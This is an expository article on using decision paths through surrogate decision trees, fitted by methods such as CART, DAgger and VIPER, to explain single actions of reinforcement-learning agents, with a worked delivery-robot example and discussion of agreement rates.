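# Decision paths through a surrogate tree as explanations of single actions by reinforcement-learning agents

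## Agents, policies and decision trees

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The result is often a neural network that performs well but that nobody can interpret. A *decision path* is one way to explain why such a system took a particular action. An engineer records what the trained system does in many situations, fits a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests) that imitates the recorded choices, and then follows the tree for the situation in question. The decision path is the sequence of tests along the way and their outcomes. For a delivery robot that interrupted its round to recharge, the path might amount to "the battery was nearly empty and the charger was some way off".

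### The agent and its policy

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, defines the *agent* as the learner and decision maker, and its *environment* as everything outside it. At each step of their interaction, the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and selects an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent to be explained is the system after training.

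A state is usually a list of readings. Each named quantity on the list is a *feature*, and a state with d features is written s = (x₁, …, x_d). In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook treats a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, because anything the agent cannot change at will lies outside it. The robot's battery is also outside the agent, which receives only a gauge reading of its charge. If the gauge is wrong, the agent acts on the wrong number, and an explanation in terms of features refers to that number, not the true charge.

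A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In the simplest case it is a function π that assigns one action to every state, a = π(s). A stochastic policy instead gives each action a probability, π(a|s). The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, states that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour, whether it is a small lookup table or an extensive computation.

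Rewards define the agent's goal. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot that collects empty cans receives +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The agent aims to maximise its total reward over the long run, commonly with later rewards discounted, as in R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Rewards change the policy during training. After training, the policy takes a state and outputs an action, and this calculation need not involve the reward.

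States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next together form a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Under this assumption, an explanation of a single action can be based on the features of the state in which the agent takes it, without reference to earlier states.

### A delivery robot and its network

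Suppose a robot carries parcels around a building. Its state has two features, *battery* (charge in per cent) and *distance* (metres to the charger), and it has two actions, *charge* and *deliver*. Its policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. At one moment, the battery is at 15 and the distance is 25, and the robot charges. The task is to explain why it chose that action.

The obvious place to look for an explanation of an action is the network itself, which can be fully open to inspection. Each unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. The last layer typically has one output per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest output. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs is tiny by current standards and has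 4,482 adjustable numbers. An engineer could follow all the arithmetic for battery 15 and distance 25 and would arrive at the action the agent takes.

The engineer would find no single number that stands for "nearly empty". Each of the 64 units in the first layer combines the battery reading with the distance reading, and the network uses the same weights to choose an action in every state. If the robot switches from delivering to charging at some level of charge, that level depends on the weights jointly and is not stored in any one of them. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) describes the knowledge in such networks as implicit. The word fits because the knowledge shows in the network's choices, while the weights are a complete record of the computation that is far too long and entangled to serve as an explanation.

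### Decision trees

A decision tree is built from parts that a person can read one at a time. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses a definition in which each internal node tests whether feature i is at most a threshold t, written x_i ≤ t, and has one branch for "yes" and another for "no". A leaf, where the branching ends, holds a label, which here is an action. Every state follows exactly one route from the top node (the *root*) to a leaf, so a tree is a function from states to actions. A deterministic policy is also a function from states to actions, so a tree can stand in for one.

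Here is a tree for the delivery robot, *tree A*:

- Battery at most 40?
  - No: **deliver**
  - Yes: distance at most 10?
    - Yes: **charge**
    - No: battery at most 20?
      - Yes: **charge**
      - No: **deliver**

When the battery is at 70, the tree's action is to deliver, reached after one test and without using distance. At 30, the action is to charge if the charger is within 10 metres and to deliver otherwise. The state to explain, battery 15 and distance 25, goes through all three tests and ends at charge, which is what the robot did.

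How much a person learns from such a tree depends on its features. Anyone can understand "battery at most 20". Liu and colleagues also grew trees for Flappy Bird, a video game in which the agent steers a bird between pipes, using the 6,400 pixels of a reduced image as features. A test on one pixel is as precise as a test on a battery, but a reader learns almost nothing from it alone, so the researchers marked the influential pixels on the picture instead.

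Tree A is a *surrogate tree*, a decision tree fitted to imitate the agent's actions. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines a surrogate model as an interpretable substitute for an opaque policy. Engineers obtain one by *distillation*, training a simpler model on the actions of a more complex one. The surrogate is separate from the agent, so changing tree A would not change the robot. In any state where the tree and the network disagree, the robot follows the network.

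The survey also reports that explanations are commonly divided by scope into *global* ones, which describe the policy as a whole, and *local* ones, which account for the choice of action in one situation. Tree A is global and a single path through it is local, so the method fits both categories. Saulières classes surrogate trees as explanations of policies, on the grounds that the explanation of any one action follows from the tree. Bastani and colleagues object that purely local methods require a data scientist to check every explanation separately, whereas one inspection of a global tree covers all its paths. The drawback of a global tree is that no path is fitted to the particular state it explains. The tests applied to the state with battery 15 and distance 25 come from a tree that had to fit all the recorded states at once, and a model fitted only to states near that one might contain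 different tests.

Researchers began extracting trees from neural networks in the mid-1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that treats a trained network as a black box, queries it and grows a tree from the outputs. On four classification tasks, including the diagnosis of heart disease, trees of at most 15 internal nodes agreed with their networks on 86 to 96 per cent of test examples. Those networks classified cases rather than acting in an environment. The technique reached reinforcement learning around 2018, although in 2017 Bastani and colleagues had extracted a tree from a non-neural controller for cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracted trees from neural policies with an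 algorithm called VIPER, in order to prove safety properties of the trees rather than to explain the policies. In the same year Liu and colleagues imitated a deep Q-network, a network that estimates the future reward of each action, and read off rules for single example states, such as a car that has almost stopped on a hillside. Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, used the decision path to answer the question "why this action?". For an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II, their simplest answer lists the features tested on the path with their current values, such as four allied units and one barracks. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, called the path a *behaviour representation*, meaning a compact local description of what the agent does, and used a language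 model to turn it into ordinary prose. They developed the method in *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), and Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) treated it at greater length in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*.

### What "why did it do that?" may ask for

Whether an explanation is good depends partly on what the listener already knows. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a man with lung disease who lives beside a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address needs to be told what particles from the incinerator do to lungs. If the listener already knows about the particles, the address is enough. Similarly, a technician who knows when the robot charges wants the battery reading, while a visitor wants to know that the battery affects what the robot does.

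Such differences concern how much of a single explanation to give. "Why did the robot charge?" is also ambiguous because it can be a request for any of three separate facts, and no knowledge of the listener settles which one is meant.

Someone who wants an action explained may want to know what *predicts* it, meaning which features of the state would have let an observer foresee it. Records of past states and actions are enough to investigate this. Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume only such records, with no access to the inside of the network or the reward function. Tree A, for example, predicts that the robot will charge when its battery is at most 20 and the charger is more than 10 metres away.

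It may be about what inside the agent *produced* the action. Something can predict an action without producing it. Suppose that the robot acts as tree A does, and that its makers add a warning lamp to its casing that lights whenever the battery is at 20 or below. A lit lamp then always predicts charging. But the lamp is not an input to the network, so removing the bulb would not change the robot's behaviour, whereas a false battery reading could. To learn what produced an action, somebody has to vary the inputs or look at the computation, because a record in which the lamp and battery always go together cannot show which of them the action depended on.

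Someone may instead ask what *goal* the action served. Charging at 15 per cent keeps the robot from running flat in the middle of its round, and if its makers set a penalty for that, as in the can-collecting example, charging protects its reward. Madumal and colleagues use rewards as a proxy for goals in this way. They acknowledge that their own earlier method, which modelled the environment and not the policy, explained why an action would be a good idea, "rather than why the agent chose it". For example, charging at 15 per cent would avoid a breakdown even if the robot had picked the action by tossing a coin, so this benefit alone does not show why the robot chose to charge.

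Some agents do use expected reward when choosing an action. A deep Q-network, for example, estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. But the estimate is a single number per action, so one cannot tell from it whether a high value for charging reflects an avoided breakdown or, say, a parcel that happens to be waiting beside the charger.

Papers on surrogate trees do not always keep these questions apart. Bastani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a tree which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" that the model performs. This is a claim about how the model produces its output, but it rests on a measurement of how well the tree predicts that output. Zhang and colleagues were more careful in 2023, writing that the path gives rules the agent *may* have reasoned with, since the tree is only an approximation. In 2025 they acknowledged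 that a decision tree does not explicitly model causality, but in the same sentence they took the rules on the path to approximate the agent's rationale and to support inferences about its intent. Whether a path supports that interpretation is disputed. A tree fitted to recorded states and actions can directly address prediction, and its value for that purpose depends on how often it chooses the same action as the agent.

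## Fitting the surrogate tree and measuring its agreement with the agent

Distillation trains the tree as a classifier that imitates the agent by predicting its action from the features of each recorded state. The tests on a decision path depend on which states are recorded, how heavily each one is weighted, and how large the tree may grow.

### Growing the tree split by split

The usual fitting algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees), which builds a tree from the root down. At each node it tries every feature and every threshold, divides the states that arrived there into two groups, and keeps the test that leaves the groups most uniform in the agent's action. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the *Gini impurity*, is

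G = 1 − Σₐ pₐ²

where pₐ is the share of states in the group in which the agent took action a. G is 0 when the agent did the same thing in all of them. With two actions it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the group divides evenly. If a test sends n_L of a node's n states to one side and n_R to the other, its gain is

ΔG = G − (n_L/n)·G_L − (n_R/n)·G_R

Suppose the record for the delivery robot holds 100 states, and the robot charged in 30 of them and delivered in 70. The impurity at the root is 1 − 0.3² − 0.7² = 0.42. The test "battery at most 40" separates 50 states in which the robot always delivered from 50 in which it charged 30 times and delivered 20 times. The impurities of the two groups are 0 and 0.48, with a weighted average of 0.24, so the gain is 0.42 − 0.24 = 0.18. The test "distance at most 10" would leave 18 charges among 30 states on one side and 12 among 70 on the other, for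 a gain of 0.08. The tree therefore uses the battery test at the root.

CART then repeats the procedure on the 50 mixed states. "Distance at most 10" splits off 18 states in which the robot always charged. Among the remaining 32, "battery at most 20" splits off 12 in which it always delivered. In the last 20 states, the robot charged 12 times and delivered 8 times. A leaf takes the majority action, so the leaf for these states becomes *charge*. The result is tree A.

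The simplest impurity measures count errors or add up their cost. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) points out that these measures do not change if the majority action on both sides of a split is the same as it was above the split. All such splits tie, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Entropy, −Σ pₐ log pₐ, and Gini impurity avoid the tie because they still fall when one side becomes purer.

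*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) defines the ideal tree as the one that, for a given depth, disagrees with the agent on the fewest recorded states. CART may not find this tree because it chooses one split at a time and never revises earlier splits.

The algorithm keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, unless engineers cap the depth, the number of leaves, or both. The trees in the 2026 paper imitate agents that communicate with one another, and each was fitted to 100,000 recorded state-action pairs, with 50 features per state. A tree has about 1,800 tests at a maximum depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a maximum depth of 20. Trees of this size are too large to read in full, but a single path has at most 15 or 20 tests.

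In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues set a much tighter cap, allowing only as many leaves as the agent has actions. The delivery robot has two actions, so its tree would keep only the test at the root. That tree would match 80 of the 100 recorded actions, compared with 92 for tree A, and would explain every charge with "the battery was at most 40".

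### States that the agent does not reach by itself

Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, investigated why some of their earlier trees had failed and found two problems with records of an agent's own runs. An agent that balances a pole well spends most of its time with the pole almost upright, so nearly identical states far outnumber those in which it had to recover. A good agent has also learned to avoid bad situations, so the record does not show what it would do in them. If the delivery robot has never let its battery fall below 5 per cent, the action that tree A gives at 3 per cent is an extrapolation.

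The gap matters most when the tree chooses the actions, because its mistakes can then compound, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose that a tree disagrees with the agent in a share ε of the states on the agent's own runs. At each of T steps, the tree may make its first mistake and enter unfamiliar states, where it could be wrong at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow as T²ε rather than Tε. With ε = 0.01 and a run of 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, compared with one expected mistake if errors did not compound.

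Their remedy is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree choose the actions, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the agent what it would do in each of those states, and use its answers as the labels.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit a new tree to all of them, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the tree that does best in validation. If an early tree keeps the robot delivering for too long, the battery will run down to 3 per cent, and the agent's choice at that level then enters the record. Ross and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T. One condition is a convex loss function. Bastani and colleagues point out that decision trees do not have one, so for trees DAgger is a heuristic without that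 guarantee.

One could also query the agent at random states, which Engelhardt and colleagues drew from a box somewhat larger than the range the agent had visited. Some of these states are impossible. A pendulum's state, for example, includes both the sine and the cosine of its angle, and two numbers picked independently will rarely belong to the same angle. Over seven control tasks, an iterative method much like DAgger was better at finding small trees that performed well than sampling at random or from the agent's own runs.

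Zhang and colleagues fit their trees with DAgger, which requires querying the agent for its action in new states. A log file is therefore not enough, but they don't need access to the agent's internals.

The case for DAgger is weaker for explanation than for control. A tree that serves only to explain never controls the robot, so its mistakes cannot compound, and most of the states that need explaining are ones the agent reaches by itself. Li and colleagues point out that the added states may include some that the agent would never encounter, yet they affect the tree's structure. They compared the states a tree visits when it plays the video game Pong with those the network visits, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.34 for VIPER, which adds states as DAgger does, and 0.09 for their own method, which used only the network's states and a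 different fitting criterion. The two methods had comparable scores in the game. The different criterion mattered, since VIPER scored −7.6 without the added states and 21 with them.

There is still a reason to add states: people tend to ask about unusual moments. If somebody carries the robot to the far end of the building when its battery is almost empty, a visitor may well want the robot's next action explained, and a tree fitted only to ordinary rounds has little to base an explanation on.

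### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every state equally. VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues developed from it, gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would be expensive. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its own policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the expected total if it follows its policy from the start. The weight of a state is

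w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the value lost by taking the worst action there. VIPER leaves CART unchanged. In each round it draws a fresh training set from the accumulated states, with probabilities proportional to w(s), and fits the tree to that. Some networks output only probabilities of actions and no estimates of reward, and for these VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability as Q.

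Suppose that at battery 15 and distance 25, charging is worth 8 to the robot and delivering is worth 2, because the robot might not get back to the charger. At battery 70 and the same distance, delivering is worth 10 and charging is worth 9. The weights are the differences between these values, 6 and 1. A record of the first state is therefore six times as likely to be drawn as a record of the second.

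The weighting makes trees much smaller for the same performance. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, while DAgger's needed 7,967. A path shrinks far less than the tree does, because the number of leaves can double with each additional level. If both trees were perfectly balanced, a path would have about 9 tests in VIPER's tree and about 12 in DAgger's. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still not the best available trade-off between size and performance.

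The weighting's effect on what the paths contain is probably more important. CART's best splits separate actions among the heavily weighted states, so a tree of limited size uses up its tests there. The tree should therefore divide dangerous regions finely, with thresholds close to the points where the agent changes its action. Where mistakes do little harm, a single leaf may cover many states in which the agent takes different actions. This is an inference from the weighting, since Bastani and colleagues report rewards and tree sizes, not agreement. If it is right, the explanation of why the robot stopped to charge at 60 per cent, when it could easily have gone on, would come from the coarse part of the tree.

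Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to prove that a policy can closely match an agent's actions and still earn far less than one that rarely matches them. In a corridor, the agent's best course is to walk left and, one cell before the end, turn off to collect a prize of T. At the right-hand end is a prize worth slightly less. A policy of always going left differs from the agent's in one cell and earns nothing, while a policy of always going right differs in nearly every cell and earns almost the full prize. VIPER's criterion favours going right, which is sensible for choosing a controller, but going left describes the agent's behaviour far more accurately.

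### Actions left over from training

VIPER and DAgger label every state with the finished agent's choice. The tree in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* instead learns from state-action pairs saved at each time step during the agent's training. This requires no extra work, and the data may cover more states, because a half-trained agent visits many that it later avoids.

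The saved actions may come from earlier policies that the agent no longer follows. Early in its training, the delivery robot might have kept delivering at battery 15 until it ran flat. Unless someone discards those steps, CART fits the tree to them as well as to the later steps in which the robot charged. The leaf then contains both actions even if the finished agent always charges there. An engineer who still has the agent can fix this with little effort by keeping the saved states and replacing each saved action with the one the finished agent chooses in that state.

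### The agreement rate

The *agreement rate*, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of test states in which the tree and the agent choose the same action. For n test states s₁, …, sₙ, a tree T and a policy π, it is

agreement = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[T(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. The test states should be ones that the algorithm did not use to fit the tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, for instance, sets aside 20,000 pairs for this purpose.

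Published rates vary widely. One of the lowest comes from *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), which fitted trees and linear models to agents playing Atari games. In the table, "capped" trees were limited to one leaf per action, and "uncapped" trees were grown until every leaf was pure. A dash means no size is available for comparison.

| Source | Task | Tree size | Agreement (%) |
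|---|---|---|---|
| *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | CartPole | 2 leaves / uncapped | 96.8 / 97.1 |
| same | MountainCar | 3 leaves / uncapped | 88.7 / 86.8 |
| same | Taxi | 6 leaves / uncapped | 82.4 / 86.2 |
| same | LunarLander | 4 leaves / uncapped | 72.8 / 72.9 |
| same | BipedalWalker | 4 leaves / uncapped | 68.0 / 69.3 |
| same | StarCraft II | 4 leaves / uncapped | 97.4 / 86.0 |
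| Zhang and colleagues | Search and rescue, six agents | 32 tests on one printed path | 82.9 to 100 |
| same | Pac-Man | 8 tests on one printed path | 77.9 |
| same | BabyAI | – | 75.0 |
| *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* | RoadRunner | – | 54.7 |

When Madumal and colleagues removed the cap on tree size, agreement rose by at most four percentage points, and on StarCraft II it fell by eleven. A likely reason is that a tree grown to pure leaves also reproduces chance patterns in its training data, which here may include the actions of policies that had not finished training. For these tasks, then, keeping paths short reduces average agreement little, if at all. But the four-leaf tree for the walking robot agrees with the agent on only 68 per cent of steps, which makes it a poor guide to the robot's actions, and growing it further hardly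 helped.

The rows are not strictly comparable, because each rate depends on the states it is averaged over. Madumal and colleagues tested on 100 episodes after training. Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes from random starting points, apparently with the tree choosing the moves, so their rates may cover states that the agent would not have reached. Their search-and-rescue agents also followed hand-written strategies. The tree for an engineer that explores before it clears rubble agreed with the agent only 82.9 per cent of the time, although one might expect a tree to copy a hand-written strategy easily.

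An agreement rate also means little without a baseline. A tree with the single leaf *deliver* would agree with the delivery robot in 70 of its 100 recorded states. Zhang and colleagues reached 100 per cent agreement on the two agents that follow a fixed pattern of movement. *ReShap* (2026), which compares trees with linear surrogates, had to omit one surrogate for two Atari games because the recorded runs contained only one action. A rule that always chose that action would agree with the agent in 100 per cent of the recorded states.

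A surrogate tree's reward can't be used in place of its agreement with the agent. The RoadRunner tree matched its agent on only 54.7 per cent of steps but scored slightly better in the game than the agent did. In MsPacman, a linear surrogate agreed on 82.9 per cent of steps but played badly. Engelhardt and colleagues report that their trees often outperformed the agents they were copied from. Such a tree is useful as a controller, but it must choose different actions from the agent in some states, and its paths in those states describe the tree's behaviour, not the agent's.

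The definition assumes a short list of actions. If the action is a continuous quantity such as a force, the tree and the agent will almost never choose exactly the same number. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) instead plots the tree's force against the network's for a pole-balancing task. The tree outputs only one force per leaf, so the points form horizontal bands around the line of perfect agreement. The plot shows how coarse the imitation is, but readers cannot compare it with the percentages in the table.

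### Agreement within one leaf

An agreement rate averages over many states, while an explanation concerns one action and uses one leaf. Suppose the engineer tests tree A on 1,000 new states of the delivery robot and separately counts those that reach the leaf where the battery is at most 20 and the charger is more than 10 metres away.

| Test states | Number | Tree and agent agree | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
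| Outside the leaf | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Inside the leaf | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 904 | 90.4% |

Tree A's overall agreement rate of 90.4 per cent would be respectable among the published results, but the rate is only 60 per cent in the leaf that contains the robot's decision to charge at battery 15 and distance 25. The robot charged in 120 of the 200 states in that leaf and went on delivering in the other 80. The conditions "battery at most 20, charger more than 10 metres away" therefore predict its action only a little better than a coin toss. Something else must separate the two groups of states, perhaps a finer threshold on the battery or a combination of battery and distance, and tree A has no test for it.

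To avoid wrong explanations, Zhang and colleagues' system explains an action only when the tree chooses the same action as the agent. This rules out explaining a charge with a path that ends in *deliver*. It does not help here, because at battery 15 and distance 25 both the tree and the robot choose to charge. The check compares their actions only in the state being explained, but the path is a rule about every state that reaches the leaf. With this check, users would receive the same explanation for each of the 120 charges and none for the 80 deliveries, so they would never see the cases in which the rule fails.

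The remedy is to report the leaf's agreement rate along with the path, but in a large tree the test set may be too small to estimate that rate well. The trees of depth 15 in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,801 leaves, so 20,000 test pairs average about 11 per leaf, and fewer than 5 at depth 20. If the tree and the agent agree on 10 of 11 states, the true rate could plausibly be from about 62 to 98 per cent. With the 200 states in the robot's leaf, the margin is about 7 points either way. An engineer who can still query the agent can get more data by generating states that satisfy the leaf's conditions and recording what the agent does in them, provided those states could occur.

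## Reading one decision path, from state to rule

Extracting a decision path from a fitted tree takes almost no computation. Zhang and colleagues fit one tree per agent and then extract a new path each time somebody asks about an action. The procedure, with a step for shortening the result, is as follows:

1. Start at the root with an empty list of conditions.
2. Apply the node's test to the state and add the outcome to the list. If the answer is "no", write down the negation, so that "distance at most 10" becomes "distance over 10".
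3. Follow the matching branch and repeat step 2 until the branch ends in a leaf.
4. If the list has several conditions on one feature, keep only the tightest upper limit and the tightest lower limit.
5. Report the remaining conditions, the leaf's action, and the share of each action among the training states in the leaf.

For the delivery robot at battery 15 and distance 25, tree A yields three conditions: battery at most 40, distance over 10, and battery at most 20. Any reading of at most 20 is also at most 40, so step 4 removes the first. The result is

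if battery ≤ 20 and distance > 10, then charge (60% charge, 40% deliver)

The shares come from the 20 training states in the leaf, and the robot charged in 12 of them. They take no extra work to add, and they show the reader that the rule has many exceptions. If CART has grown the tree until every leaf is pure, however, the shares are always 100 per cent and no longer show this. An engineer then needs the leaf's agreement rate on new states.

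### What merging saves and what it loses

Merging helps most when a tree repeatedly tests a few numerical features. A path that tests d features needs at most 2d limits, so 15 tests on the robot's two features would shrink to at most four limits.

A tree has no reason to test a yes-or-no feature twice on the same path, so these features leave no repeated conditions to merge. In Zhang and colleagues' search-and-rescue task, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims in a building of 20 rooms. Five yes-or-no features describe each room, 100 in all, and one printed path tests 32 of them. Knowledge of the environment can shorten this list. Thirteen of the conditions each rule out one room as the engineer's position. Since the engineer is always in exactly one room, these combine into a single condition that the engineer is in one of the other seven. Five conditions on the medic's position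 combine in the same way, which reduces the list from 32 conditions to 16.

The shorter list also makes it easier to see that the path does not determine the engineer's location. The explanation printed with the path gives the location as room (0, 2), but this is inferred from the recorded move, one room east to (1, 2).

Merging discards the order of the tests. CART puts a test near the root because it separates the training states well, and a network like the one that controls the delivery robot receives all its inputs at once, so the order is no evidence that the agent considered one feature before another. *Understanding Your Agent* describes a path as an ordered set of rules, and the order can look meaningful when it matches the agent's behavior. For example, the paths for an engineer that explores before it clears rubble test whether rooms have been explored before testing whether they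 contain rubble.

### A rule for a whole region

Every state that satisfies the conditions on a path reaches the same leaf. The path is therefore a rule for a *region* of states, although somebody extracted it to explain only one. With single-feature tests, the region has the form

R = {s : lᵢ < xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every feature i}

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits left after merging, and a limit is infinite if the path does not set one. With two features the region is a rectangle, and with more it is a box in as many dimensions as there are features. The regions of a tree cover all possible states without overlapping. Tree A has four:

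| Region | Tree's action | Training states | Robot charged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery over 40 | deliver | 50 | 0 |
| Battery at most 40, distance at most 10 | charge | 18 | 18 |
| Battery over 20 and at most 40, distance over 10 | deliver | 12 | 0 |
| Battery at most 20, distance over 10 | charge | 20 | 12 |

A robot with its battery at 19 and the charger 200 metres away gets the same explanation as a robot with its battery at 15 and the charger 25 metres away. With the battery at 21 and the charger 25 metres away, the tree's action is to deliver.

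Some explanations, such as the StarCraft II answer in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the current values of the tested features but leave out the limits. In that form, the robot's explanation would be "because the battery is at 15 and the charger is 25 metres away". This tells a reader which features the tree tested, but not whether the action would have been the same with the battery at 16. Adding the limits turns this description of one moment into a rule that a reader can check against other moments.

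Engelhardt and colleagues give the regions as one reason to trust a tree, because the tree makes the same decision everywhere within a region. With a network, nobody knows in advance which neighbouring states share an action. The researchers plot the actions for MountainCar, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. The network's map contains stray patches, some in states that the car never visits, while a small tree's map consists of a few areas with straight edges.

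This guarantee covers only the tree. The delivery robot kept delivering in 8 of the 20 training states in its region, so its own action varies there. *STACHE* (2025) defines a region for the agent itself, the *robustness region*, which is the set of states near the one in question in which the agent's action stays the same. Around battery 15 and distance 25, the robustness region would exclude every state in which the robot delivered, including those that satisfy tree A's rule. It therefore better shows how stable the robot's decision was, but its shape depends on the network and may be too irregular to describe with a short list of conditions.

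### When the tree and the agent disagree

Zhang and colleagues' check withholds an explanation unless the tree and the agent choose the same action, so actions go unexplained wherever the two disagree. With the agreement rates reported earlier, that would be about 22 per cent of Pac-Man's moves, 25 per cent in BabyAI, and 17 per cent for the engineer that explores first. These figures assume that the states people ask about resemble the test states. People are more likely to ask about surprising actions, which a small tree is also more likely to get wrong, so the share left unexplained may be higher in practice.

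Disagreements between the tree and the agent may be spread unevenly across states. In the delivery robot's test, 80 of the 96 disagreements fell in the single region that contains battery 15 and distance 25. A system that shows the user "the tree predicted that the robot would charge here, but it delivered" would at least reveal where the tree is unreliable.

Passing the check is also only modest evidence for the path, especially when the agent has few actions. A tree that chose between charging and delivering by tossing a coin would match the robot half the time. If the agent's policy is stochastic, the same state can pass the check on one occasion and fail it on another. For example, if the agent charges in a state with probability 0.6 and the tree's action there is to charge, the system will explain the agent's action 60 per cent of the time and give no explanation otherwise.

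### Tree size and how local the explanation is

A larger tree divides the states into smaller regions, so its paths are more specific to each state. In a tree as small as Madumal and colleagues allow, each action may have only one leaf, so every state assigned that action has the same path. In the robot's two-leaf tree, the explanation for charging at 39 per cent is the same as for charging at 5 per cent. This path is a global summary of when the robot charges and contains little information about any particular charge.

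Capping the number of leaves does not guarantee one leaf per action. CART could give a common action two leaves and a rare action none. The tree would then never choose the rare action, and the matching check would block an explanation every time the agent took it.

The smallest possible tree has no tests, so its path is empty and the path's region is the entire state space. *ReShap* contains two such trees, fitted to the single-action records of MsPacman (173,506 states) and RoadRunner (278,159 states). A prompt that asks a language model to trace the path through the tree, as the one in *ReShap* does, would give the model no tests to follow.

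At the other extreme, a tree might have a separate leaf for nearly every training state. Its paths would be very specific, but each would rest on one or two observations. Engineers usually limit a tree's depth to prevent this overfitting, and *Understanding Your Agent* adds that the limit keeps paths short enough for a language model's prompt.

Between these extremes, a longer path is not necessarily more reliable. In the two-leaf tree, the robot charged in 30 of the 50 training states that satisfy "battery at most 40", or 60 per cent. Tree A applies two more tests to the state at battery 15 and distance 25, and the robot charged in 12 of the 20 training states in that leaf, also 60 per cent. The additional tests improved the tree elsewhere by separating out 18 states in which the robot always charged and 12 in which it always delivered. For this state, they made the explanation narrower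 but no more accurate on the training data.

### How far each test moved the tree

The engineer can also use the training states to check whether a condition favoured the action being explained. For each point on the path, the engineer computes the share of states at that point in which the agent took that action, and how much the share changed from the previous point.

| Point on the path | Training states | Robot charged in | Share | Change in points |
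|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 100 | 30 | 30% | – |
| Battery at most 40 | 50 | 30 | 60% | +30 |
| Distance over 10 | 32 | 12 | 37.5% | −22.5 |
| Battery at most 20 | 20 | 12 | 60% | +22.5 |

The changes add up to the difference between the root and the leaf: 30 + 30 − 22.5 + 22.5 = 60.

The condition on distance counted *against* charging. When the battery was at most 40, the robot charged in all 18 states with the charger within 10 metres, but in only 12 of the 32 in which it was further away. "The battery was nearly empty and the charger was some way off" sounds like two reasons to charge. On these figures, a better wording would be "the battery was nearly empty, although the charger was some way off". A bare list of conditions cannot distinguish "and" from "although". (Whether the tree needed the condition on distance at all is a separate matter.)

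These step-by-step figures depend on the order of the tests, but the rule and the region do not. If a tree tested distance before the battery and ended with the same leaf, the share would fall from 30 per cent to 17.1 per cent (12 charges in 70 states), then rise to 37.5 and then to 60. Distance would account for −12.9 points instead of −22.5, and the two battery tests together for +42.9 instead of +52.5.

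Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging a feature's effect over every order in which the features could become known. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) compute exact Shapley values for surrogate trees with the TreeSHAP algorithm. They use the values to measure how far each feature moves a prediction from the average prediction.

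Tree A has two features, so there are only two orders to consider. When a feature is unknown, a common version of the calculation averages the branches of each test on it, weighted by the number of training states in each:

- With neither feature known, the predicted share of charging is 30 per cent.
- With only the battery known to be 15, it is (18/50) · 100 + (32/50) · 60 = 74.4 per cent.
- With only the distance known to be 25, it is (50/100) · 0 + (50/100) · 37.5 = 18.75 per cent.
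- With both known, it is 60 per cent.

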